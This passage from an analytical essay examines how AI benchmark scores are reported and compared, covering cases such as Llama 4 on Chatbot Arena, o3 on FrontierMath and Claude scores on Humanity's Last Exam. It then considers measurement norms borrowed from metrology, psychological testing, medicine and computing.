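Omissions are the hardest problem to find. Baack and colleagues think companies probably run more benchmarks than they announce, and 27 of the 139 releases they examined highlighted none. A reader can look in the company's previous announcement for tests missing from the new one. A test may be missing because it is saturated, but that is less plausible if rivals still report it and get very different scores.

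The last question matters even when the other six have good answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts were grouped in families of four similar ones. The top five models got 96–98% right on single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Much of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right 89% of the time. But a reader who saw only "97%" might well conclude that the model never fails at simple tasks.

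### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of a score that belonged to a different version of the model. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors type a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Each model's rating is based on these votes, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced a rating of 1,417, which put the model in second place.

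The announcement attributed this rating to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation and which people could not download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd after LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, added it. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was customised to please voters. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test items.

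A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the months before the Llama 4 release. Developers could try several variants and publish only the best result, and a few large companies did much more of this than anyone else.

Picking the best of many variants inflates a rating just as picking the best of several runs does. If all 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after publication would gradually correct this error. Private testing also lets a company learn what voters like and tune its model accordingly, an advantage that new votes would not remove.

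LMArena answered that the paper contained factual errors, that any developer could test models before release, and that doing so helps developers find out what people prefer. This is a fair defence of private testing, since a company that releases its most popular variant gives users something they like, but it is a weaker defence of publishing one result out of 27 without mentioning the rest. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the leaderboard, so the critics had an interest in the outcome too.

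### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them, when no other model had solved more than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

Chance cannot explain the 15-point gap. Epoch AI used 290 problems and thought that OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180, which gives the gap a standard error of about 4 points. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, or that the different set of problems was responsible. An OpenAI employee said that the released o3 was tuned more for speed and everyday use than the December version. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, close to Epoch AI's later result, but the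 higher one made the headlines.

No one has shown that either score was false. Meta's experimental model did get its rating, and there is no good reason to doubt that some version of o3 solved a quarter of the problems. Readers were wrong to infer that the model they could use would do as well. Meta had disclosed the difference in a few words. OpenAI could not have described in December how a product released in April would differ, but it could have repeated the test on the released version and published the result next to the old one.

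When someone accuses a company of cheating, it matters whether the score is false or is true but reported without the test conditions. The company needs to retract a false score. If only the conditions are missing, it can add them, which usually narrows the claim.

The dispute is not evidence of what current models can do. In mid-2026 Epoch AI ran several models on its own standard scaffold with maximum reasoning effort. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, and GPT-5.5 solved about 75%. This comparison avoids the problem with o3 because one organisation tested all the models in the same way.

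### When a second model answers the question

A newer version of the first question arose with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, because some answers attributed to it came from another model. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. When they flag a request, a fallback can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with this feature switched on and found that the fallback was used in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions. Anthropic had reported under 5% of sessions on average. The two figures are compatible, since biology and chemistry questions make up a smaller share of ordinary use than of benchmarks.

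*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam but still scored 53%, the highest result at the time. In several outside tests, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the prompts it refused, but considerably lower when testers counted refusals as failures.

Suppose Opus 4.8 answered half of the refused questions correctly, which would contribute 4.5 of the 53 points. An evaluator could then report any of three scores:

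| How the evaluator counts refused questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Use the second model's answers | 53.0% |
| Count them as failures | 48.5% |
| Leave them out | 53.3% |

The first score is the best guide for customers who will use the fallback, and the second is best for those who won't. None of the three measures what the underlying model could do without safeguards. Leaving out the refused questions also changes the test, because those questions may be harder or easier than the rest.

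Outside tests can also correct a complaint that is unfair to the company. In July, many users thought that Fable 5 had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, reports that an outside tester found within a day that the safeguards were instead handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The post also says that Fable 5 itself had not changed, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the handovers, because outsiders can't inspect a closed model's parameters.

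Anthropic's reporting then improved. In September it released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 with the full safeguards and Claude Mythos 5.1 with fewer. As paddo describes, Anthropic put both in the same results table for the first time. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and in a footnote Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that had interfered with unrelated tasks. Some of the gap may be noise, but a buyer could see roughly how much the safeguards lowered the score without waiting for an outsider to measure it.

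### Two current scores on Humanity's Last Exam

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. A month earlier, the testing company Artificial Analysis had reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam. Because the scores come from different versions of the exam, they don't show that Fable 5.2 is six points better than Opus 5.5.

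| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 74.2% | 68% |
| Who reported it | The developer | An outside tester |
| Test | Humanity's Last Exam | HLE-Diamond |
| Number of questions | 2,500 in the full exam | 1,000 |
| Tools | Yes | No |
| Standard error | 0.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 95% interval | 72.5% to 75.9% | 65.1% to 70.9% |

The standard errors use the simple formula for one run, and the first assumes that Anthropic used all 2,500 questions. The two models took different tests under different rules, and no standard error accounts for those differences. If the two scores had come from separate random samples of the same kind of question, the 6.2-point gap would have a standard error of 1.7 and would be statistically significant.

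#### Tools

Tools alone could account for the gap. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on the benchmark, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and a budget of up to 3 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If tools also added 7.9 points to Fable 5.2's score, the model would score about 66% without them, slightly below Opus 5.5's 68%. That comparison would still be unsound because the questions differ, but it shows that the order of the two models could easily reverse.

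Web search also changes what the exam measures. Scale Labs, part of the company that co-developed the exam, explains that during development its makers used models with search to find questions that were easy to look up. They removed these questions and replaced some of them from a reserve. Today's models can probably find answers that those older models missed, so a score with tools is better evidence that a model can research a difficult question than that it knows the answer.

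#### Questions and errors

Scores under the name "Humanity's Last Exam" may come from at least three sets of questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the exam's paper in the journal Nature, describes the full set of 2,500 questions, some of which include images. Artificial Analysis used only the 2,158 text questions in its own tests on the original exam, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, 500 on reasoning and 500 on knowledge, and 272 of them include images. Artificial Analysis warns that its scores on the original exam and on HLE-Diamond are not directly comparable, even though it ran both tests.

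Errors in the answer key also affect the original exam. FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. If 29% of all the exam's answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 71%, less than Fable 5.2 did. So the error rate for the whole exam is probably lower, plausibly because mathematics makes up much of it and its answers are easier to check. The model may also have sometimes given the same wrong answer as the key, either because it had seen the key in training or because it made the same mistake as the question's writer.

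The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built HLE-Diamond by cleaning up the original HLE questions with help from researchers. Correcting wrong answers should raise the scores of good models, while dropping easy questions would lower them. Nobody can convert scores between the two versions without running the same model on both.

#### What the methodology pages disclose

Artificial Analysis discloses most of what a reader needs to interpret the 68%. It ran every question once, without tools, using the exam's official prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna graded the answers with the official grading instructions. The company also publishes separate scores for reasoning and knowledge, which are useful but less precise, since 500 questions give a standard error of about 2 points.

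According to the page, models that cannot take images receive only the text of the 272 image questions, but the company still grades these models on all 1,000 questions. A ranking alone would not show this. If such a model answered every text question correctly and every image question incorrectly, it would score 72.8%. A buyer who needs a model only for text should ask for its score on the text questions.

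The HLE-Diamond questions are public, so a model may have seen them in training, and switching off its tools does nothing to prevent this.

Anthropic has published details about how it produced some of its scores labelled "with tools". *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the tools and token budget for Mythos Preview, and describes two precautions against looking up the answers. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 read all the transcripts for signs that the model had found answers to the exam online, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. These are good precautions, but Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, so one Anthropic model was marking another.

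A reader who wants to rely on the 74.2% should look for the same details about Fable 5.2 and also check whether its safeguards were on during the test. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The exam includes many biology and chemistry questions, so if the safeguards were on, the reader also needs to know whether a second model answered the questions they blocked.

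With those details, "Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with web search" would be a well-supported claim. "Fable 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5" may be true, but these two scores are poor evidence for it. Better evidence would come from running both models on HLE-Diamond without tools, using the same grader, and comparing the results question by question. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the 1,000 questions would reliably reveal a gap of about 4 points or more.

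### What outside testers can settle

An outside tester can check whether the model that customers use gets roughly the advertised score, and can compare many models under one procedure. The tester usually has no competing product. The developer's score is probably sound if the tester's result is close to it. When the two are far apart, the first explanations to consider are a different model version or different settings, as with o3.

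Independent scores also change, and small differences between them mean as little as they do in an announcement. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 (with fallback) at 55.5% on Humanity's Last Exam and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. The test has 2,158 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the 0.6-point gap is too small to rank the two models reliably. Fable 5's score had been 53% in June, but the model may not have improved at all. Artificial Analysis (2026) had just updated several of its tests, including this one, and reported that better grading had raised scores slightly. Independent scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the test.

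Repeating a test with tools can be expensive. At Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens, a question that used a full budget of 3 million tokens would cost about $24, and the whole exam would cost about $60,000 if every question used that much. Most questions would use far less, but the cost may still explain why an outside tester would run the exam without tools.

Outside testers cannot rule out contamination, however much they spend. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its overall index in September to make gaming harder, but readers then have to trust the tester's judgement of items they cannot inspect. Independent testing also doesn't make a benchmark valid. If the questions don't cover the claimed ability, an outside tester will get the same misleading score as the developer.

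#### Access

Developers decide what outsiders can test. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers for beneficial work in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Testers without this access can test only Fable 5.2, so they can't check claims about what the model does with fewer safeguards. This limit matters most for claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

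Outside evaluators are getting more access to AI companies, but more access does not guarantee better evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, and asks how to make sure that the results are useful. An evaluator who has only a week and cannot see the logs may learn less about a model than a customer who has used it for months.

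Readers often hear about outside testing only from the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says in its summary that external testing "produced findings consistent with" the company's own conclusion about how far the model can speed up AI research. This gives the conclusion some support, but "consistent with" could describe anything from a close replication to a test too weak to find a problem. The reader needs to know who did the testing, what they could see, and whether they were free to publish a different conclusion.

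Even an honest summary of an outside evaluation can contain mistakes, which is a good reason to read the evaluator's own report whenever there is one. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and corrected it the next day. One correction made the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, match the latest version of the group's report. Another renamed an internal version of a capability index so that readers would not confuse it with the public leaderboard. Anthropic deserves credit for listing these changes at the front of the document.

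#### Dependence on developers

Outside evaluators also depend on developers for money, early access and sometimes the test itself. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI held back a small set. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this until around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI still published the o3 result that embarrassed OpenAI, so funding does not always lead to a favourable result. But readers could not take the risk of bias into account while the arrangement was secret.

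Developers also influence benchmarks by writing some of them. In the data from Baack and colleagues, 43.9% of benchmark authors worked in industry, counting only benchmarks that companies highlighted in 2025. For benchmarks released that year and highlighted by American and European developers, the share was 64.5%. Industry authors may write excellent tests, and some work for companies that don't build models. *Humanity's First Exam* comes from Google, which tested its own models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google published only about a fifth of the prompts, which protects the rest from contamination but limits what its rivals can check.

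Using LLM judges also makes a benchmark depend on the companies under test, since the best judges are usually those companies' models. For one of its benchmarks of office work, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce any bias a judge may have towards its own family of models. The panel helps with that bias, but not with biases that all three judges share, such as a preference for long or polished answers.

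For a costly decision, a buyer can avoid most of these limits by running a small private test like the software company's. The test will not show which of two models with similar abilities is better, but it can show whether a model that scored 74.2% on an exam fails at half of the buyer's work. The developer and the outside tester probably haven't checked that.

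## Norms that could be taken from metrology, psychological testing, medicine and computing

Kitchen scale makers check their scales against known weights, so buyers rarely have to test them, but buyers of AI models have no such assurance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, states that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Metrology (the science of measurement), psychological testing, medicine and computing have each faced similar problems and developed norms that AI evaluators could borrow.

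### Metrology: defining the quantity

Until the 1980s, laboratories in different countries had no common way to state how uncertain a measurement was. According to NIST, the international committee for weights and measures asked for a guide in 1985. That guide, known as the GUM, is now the usual reference, and its terms appear in a companion vocabulary, JCGM (2012).

A metrologist starts by defining the measurand, the quantity to be measured, in enough detail that two laboratories would measure the same thing. JCGM gives the example of a steel rod. If the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C and the room is at 23 °C, the laboratory has to correct for the expansion. A benchmark score depends on the whole test set-up, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) points out that it also depends on the date of the test. For the software company, a proper measurand would be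 the share of small Java bugs that one named version of model A fixes to the maintainers' satisfaction, with one two-hour attempt at each, using the company's scaffold.

Anything left open in the definition of what is being measured creates definitional uncertainty, which sets a practical minimum for the total uncertainty. Suppose the definition doesn't specify whether an ugly but working bug fix counts as a success. If 62% of the fixes are fully acceptable and another 10% work but are ugly, the success rate is between 62% and 72%, and testing another thousand bugs would not narrow that range.

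Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo proposed treating benchmarks as measuring instruments in *Metrology for AI* (2019). They pointed out that researchers often compare two systems on a dataset without asking whether the dataset is precise enough to detect the difference between them. Their example was WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity. Under their proposal, even a change to the raters' instructions would create a new instrument. Few researchers seem to have adopted the proposal, since most benchmark papers still leave out error bars.

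### An uncertainty budget for a benchmark score

An uncertainty budget lists the sources of error in a measurement, the method used to estimate each one, and how they combine. Type A estimates come from statistical analysis of repeated measurements, and Type B estimates come from anything else, such as published values or experience.

In the earlier example, maintainers accepted 62% of model A's fixes, with a 95% interval of 54% to 69%. That interval covered only the choice of bugs and the model's luck on a single attempt. A fuller budget, with invented standard errors in percentage points, might look like this:

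| Source of error | Type | The company's own set-up | Any sensible set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of bugs and luck on one attempt | A | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Which maintainers did the reviews | A | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Changes in how the provider serves the model | B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wording of the prompt | A | fixed | 1.5 |
| Memory and time limits | B | fixed | 1.7 |
| Combined | | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| 95% interval for the score | | 52% to 72% | 51% to 73% |

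For the memory and time limits, the engineers assumed that another reasonable choice could shift the score by up to 3 points either way, with every value in that range equally likely. The standard deviation is then 3/√3, or 1.7 points. If the sources are independent, their squares add up, so for the company's own set-up the total is

√(4.0² + 3.0² + 1.0²) = 5.1

The prompt and the limits are part of the measurand when the company makes a claim about its own set-up. If the company is instead telling other companies what model A can do with these bugs, the prompt and the limits become sources of error. The lower end of the interval then falls to 51%, which only just supports the claim that maintainers would accept at least half of the fixes.

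The budget also shows where more work would help. Using four times as many maintainers would halve the second entry and reduce the total from 5.1 to 4.4 points. Halving the effect of the provider's changes would hardly alter the total.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) comes close to a real uncertainty budget. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, Messing had three LLM judges grade 141 replies and calculated how much each source contributed to the variance of the average score. The choice of judge contributed 43.8%, disagreements between judges over particular replies 16.7%, and prompt wording less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the choice of questions. In the safety study and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors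 were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

The sources of error differ so much between benchmarks that evaluators cannot copy someone else's error budget. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), variation in the models' replies contributed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as the judging did. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 runs of one 95-task benchmark with the same configuration. That benchmark uses an LLM to rewrite part of the marking scheme for every run, so two runs may grade the same task by different criteria. Messing suggests running a small pilot study with several prompts and judges to find the largest sources of error before the main test.

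A budget covers only the errors that someone thought to include, and it can't show whether the benchmark is valid.

Official bodies have started to adapt these methods. Princeton University notes that NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks draws on the institute's general guide to uncertainty, Possolo's *Simple Guide for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (2015). EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, has outlined research to prepare an extension of the GUM to AI.

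### Reference models and comparisons between laboratories

A laboratory can get the same result every time and still be wrong. One safeguard is to check its equipment by measuring a reference material, a sample with a certified value. Young fields have to create their own reference materials. *Towards defining reference materials for extracellular vesicle size, concentration, refractive index* (2020) sets out what this would take for extracellular vesicles, the tiny particles that cells release.

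An AI equivalent of a reference material could be an open-weight model with an agreed score on a benchmark. Evaluators would run it before testing a new model, and a score far from the agreed value would suggest a fault in their set-up. Anyone can copy a model's parameters exactly, whereas physical reference materials lose accuracy as laboratories calibrate one against another. The model also can't learn leaked answers after its release, so if its score changes, something in the test has changed.

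LLM judges need a similar check. In *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of mental-health benchmarks, newer judges from OpenAI and Google consistently scored the same replies lower than older judges did. Running each new judge on a fixed set of expert-graded replies would reveal such a shift before anyone mistook it for a change in the models being tested.

Laboratories also compare their results with each other. The Dutch metrology institute VSL explains in *Proficiency Testing* that internal audits alone cannot detect systematic errors that develop over time. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, therefore requires them to take part in proficiency tests or other comparisons between laboratories.

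Government institutes have tried this with AI. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on GSM8K. Their first results differed by more than 5 percentage points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The institutes shared their code and logs, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted answers and how much text the model could write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the American institute and 94.8% for the British one.

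Metrologists often judge such a comparison by dividing the gap between two results by the 95% margin of error for that gap. A ratio above 1 suggests a problem. If Singapore's first result had a standard error of about 0.8 points and the American result 0.5, the margin was 1.96 × √(0.8² + 0.5²) = 1.8 points, and the 6.5-point gap gave a ratio of 6.5/1.8 = 3.6. After the correction, the ratio was about 0.1. The ratio for the British and American results was about 1.0, which is borderline. All three institutes used the same problems, so their sampling errors partly cancel, and the true margins are smaller and the ratios larger than calculated here. The British institute used different worked examples in its prompt, which may explain the remaining gap.

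The Network has since moved on to agents. Its third joint exercise, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

These comparisons find only faults that the laboratories do not share. If all three institutes had used the same faulty software, they would have agreed on the wrong score. A reference model also has to resemble the models under test. Llama 3.1 writes fairly short answers, so it might get its usual score on a set-up that cuts off a newer model in the middle of its reasoning.

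### What traceability could mean without a unit

In metrology, a measurement is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to an agreed reference, with each calibration adding some uncertainty. UKAS's *M3003 The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2023) describes how a laboratory compares its thermometer with a better one, which was itself compared with a still better one, and so on, usually back to a national metrology institute.

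Reasoning has no unit for such a chain to lead back to. The share of items a model answers correctly is a genuine quantity, because it comes from counting. Ability is at best what JCGM calls an ordinal quantity, one that can be ranked but not added or divided. Even if model A reasons better than model B, we can't say that it reasons twice as well. A rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark may also reflect a different improvement in ability than a rise from 80% to 90%.

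Other ordinal quantities are still useful in industry. Rockwell hardness depends on a fixed procedure for pressing a hard point into metal. Laboratories measure a fuel's octane number by comparing it, in a standard engine, with mixtures of two reference fuels. An AI evaluator could similarly trace a score to an exact set of items and a reference protocol, or report how a model compares with several frozen reference models. Either approach would make results from different evaluators comparable, though it would not show that the scale measures reasoning.

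METR's time horizon comes closer to having a unit, because it measures task length in hours of human work. Those hours depend on who did the tasks and how well they knew the work, so the measure is traceable to a sample of human performance rather than a fixed standard.

A full record of logs and settings is also valuable, but the traceability it provides is different from metrological traceability. JCGM distinguishes a document's history from a chain of calibrations. It also warns that even a metrologically traceable result may contain mistakes or be too imprecise for its purpose.

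### Accreditation

Under ISO/IEC 17025, an accreditation body checks whether a laboratory is competent to do particular tests, so a customer can rely on the laboratory without inspecting it. The standard also has detailed requirements for evaluating uncertainty and stating it in test reports (ILAC, 2021).

Accreditation has reached some neighbouring fields. CLR Labs, a French laboratory that tests biometric systems, has won ISO 17025 accreditation (Biometric Update, *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*). In June 2026, the American accreditation body ANAB (2026) accredited an NVIDIA laboratory under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. The laboratory inspects robots and other physical AI systems for safety. It serves companies that build with NVIDIA's own safety platform, so an accredited tester may still have a commercial interest.

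Accreditation is difficult to apply to language model testing mainly because it works best with stable methods. Benchmarks go out of use so quickly that a laboratory might be accredited for a test just as it became saturated. It would make more sense to accredit laboratories for general skills, such as controlling settings, checking the judges that score answers and calculating uncertainty.

### Psychological testing: validating a stated use

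*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that measuring an AI system's behaviour may be more like psychological testing than physical metrology. Psychologists also measure abilities that nobody can observe directly, and test publishers have an interest in overstating what their products measure. American professional bodies began issuing common recommendations in 1954. These became the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose current edition dates from 2014.

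Under the *Standards*, a test's developer has to state each intended interpretation and use of the scores, then provide evidence for each. A reading test that is suitable for finding pupils who need help may be unsuitable for ranking their teachers. Anyone who uses a score in a way that nobody has validated must justify that use, with new evidence if necessary.

Benchmark creators could follow this norm by listing the claims that their evidence supports. A company that made a different claim would then have to supply the missing evidence. With GPQA, for example, the company that used the phrase "graduate level reasoning" would have to justify it, since the benchmark's creators had a different purpose.

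Salaudeen and colleagues have built a similar framework for AI, described earlier, but evaluators are not required to use it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excluded the interpretation of results from its July 2026 guidance. Psychologists' standards, by contrast, have some legal support. In the United States, an employer whose hiring test disproportionately excludes a protected group may have to show that the test is relevant to the job. A company that overstates its model's reasoning ability faces no comparable requirement to validate the claim.

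Exam boards compare two editions of an exam by putting some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both. Suppose this year's candidates do 3 points better on the anchors but 5 points worse on the whole exam. The candidates are probably more able, so the new exam must be harder. AI evaluators have an easier option, since they can give both editions to the same models, which don't get tired or remember the first test. Running about 20 models on Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond would give a rough conversion between scores, though it might not hold for a model much better than those 20.

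#### A few dozen related models

Methods that rely on large, varied groups of people transfer less well to AI models. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.7. With 1,000 independent test takers, the 95% interval would be 0.67 to 0.73. With 50 independent models, it would be 0.52 to 0.82. But AI models are not independent, because developers release several versions of the same model and train on similar data. If the 50 models provided only as much information as 15 independent ones, the interval would be 0.29 to 0.89, which is too wide to show whether the two benchmarks measure almost the same ability or quite different ones.

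*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made estimates of item difficulty and model rankings unstable. There is also no obvious population of models to sample from. Next year's models may work differently, and two benchmarks that correlate today may stop correlating when developers start training for one of them.

This is a strong objection to searching for the basic dimensions of AI ability in a leaderboard, but a much weaker one to methods that don't need a population of models. Messing, for example, treats the models as a fixed list and generalises only over items and prompts. Evaluators can also repeat a test hundreds of times without the model learning from it, which is impossible with people.

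Numerical thresholds, such as a minimum level of agreement between graders, need similar care. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. The correction matters when most answers get the same grade, because graders will then often agree by chance. If two graders each accept 90% of replies at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 91% is then only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

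Caban also objects that AI researchers describe agreement as "moderate" or "substantial" using a popular scale developed for human raters in behavioural science. The objection is sound, but the proposed replacements, such as 0.80 for decisions about deployment, are also judgement calls. LLM judges may agree with each other because they share a bias, which no agreement threshold can detect. The 55 papers were not a random sample, so 26 of 55 is not a reliable estimate of how common the omission is across the field.

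### Medicine: recording the plan in advance

Drug trials with disappointing results often used to go unpublished. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with records at the US drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, three were published as negative or unclear results. Most of the rest were never published, and some were published as if they had been positive.

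Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before the first patient enrols. Registration creates a public record of the trial and of the outcome that counts as success. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large, publicly funded American trials on heart disease. Before 2000, when registration became a requirement for these trials, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard treatments that new ones were compared with, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

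For registration to work, someone also has to compare the registered plan with the published article. Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading journals in *COMPare* (2019), and found problems serious enough to write a correction letter for each of 58 trials.

An AI evaluator can preregister the items, protocol, number of runs and analysis. The three safety institutes suggested this after their GSM8K results diverged, and Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds for the study of economic benchmarks in advance. But a developer could secretly run a benchmark in an afternoon, see the score, and then register the plan. This is much harder with a clinical trial, which involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients.

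Preregistration is therefore most convincing when the developer could not have seen the items. In March, the software company could publish a plan to run model A once on every bug that customers report in April. For a public benchmark, an outside organisation could keep the items private and publish the number of times each developer has tested a model on them. Readers would have seen Llama 4's Chatbot Arena rating quite differently if it had appeared next to the number of variants tested privately, which was 27.

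### Whether reporting checklists work

In 1996, medical researchers and editors introduced CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials. It covers details such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and how many patients dropped out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an extension, CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items for trials of medical AI, including the version of the algorithm.

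There is modest evidence that CONSORT improves reporting. Lucy Turner and colleagues (2012), in a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined studies covering more than 16,000 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. Better journals may also have been more likely to endorse it. Many journals merely recommended the checklist to authors, so the review is better evidence about endorsement than about strict enforcement.

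An experiment on a similar checklist for animal research gave a more discouraging result. Hair and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned about 1,700 PLOS ONE manuscripts to two groups and required a completed checklist from only one. None of the published papers in either group complied fully. Full compliance is a demanding target, but the result is good evidence that requiring a form achieves little if nobody checks the answers.

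The machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, with questions about data, code, settings and error bars. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. The rise can't all be credited to the checklist, because NeurIPS had also begun telling authors that it expected them to share code, and the practice was already spreading. Researchers marked error bars as not applicable to their results in 36% of submissions.

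That answer would be right for a purely theoretical paper, but authors can also use it to avoid the question. Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark papers from leading conferences had no uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. In machine learning, much as in medicine, a checklist can encourage a visible step such as posting code, but reviewers have to enforce the rest.

Reporting alone also can't correct a bad analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code, though sharing does let other people find the errors. The same paper proposes 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly give some people access to AI and compare their work with that of people not given access. Medicine's norms fit these experiments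 much better than they fit benchmarks, because the subjects are people and researchers can't quickly rerun the study without anyone knowing.

### Computing: rules for rival vendors

Computer companies had disputes in the 1980s that resemble today's arguments over model scores. Buyers such as banks wanted to know how many transactions a system could handle per second. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and two dozen colleagues published a test called DebitCredit, which imitated bank customers making deposits and withdrawals. Shanley's *History and Overview of the TPC* (1998) describes how vendors left out difficult parts of the test and still advertised the results. Some ran a version without the network and terminals that real customers would use.

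Eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988 to end these arguments, and it published its first benchmark the following year. Its rules cover the whole path from test to advertisement:

- **Run rules** specify the workload, the permitted settings and the required response times.
- **Full disclosure** means publishing the configuration, tuning and price in enough detail for a competitor to repeat the test.
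- **Audits** by certified outsiders take place before publication for the main benchmarks, and other members can then challenge a result.
- **Fair-use rules** limit public claims. For example, a vendor that advertises its speed must also give the price for that performance.

The price rule stops a company from winning with a machine that is too expensive to sell. An AI equivalent would require every score to be reported with its cost per task, which would help readers interpret results that took 100 attempts or a huge token budget.

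The rules did not end gaming. In 1993 a research firm accused Oracle of adding a database feature just to improve its TPC score. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules. The TPC then banned "benchmark specials", features that improve a test result but are of no real use to customers.

#### SPEC and two kinds of score

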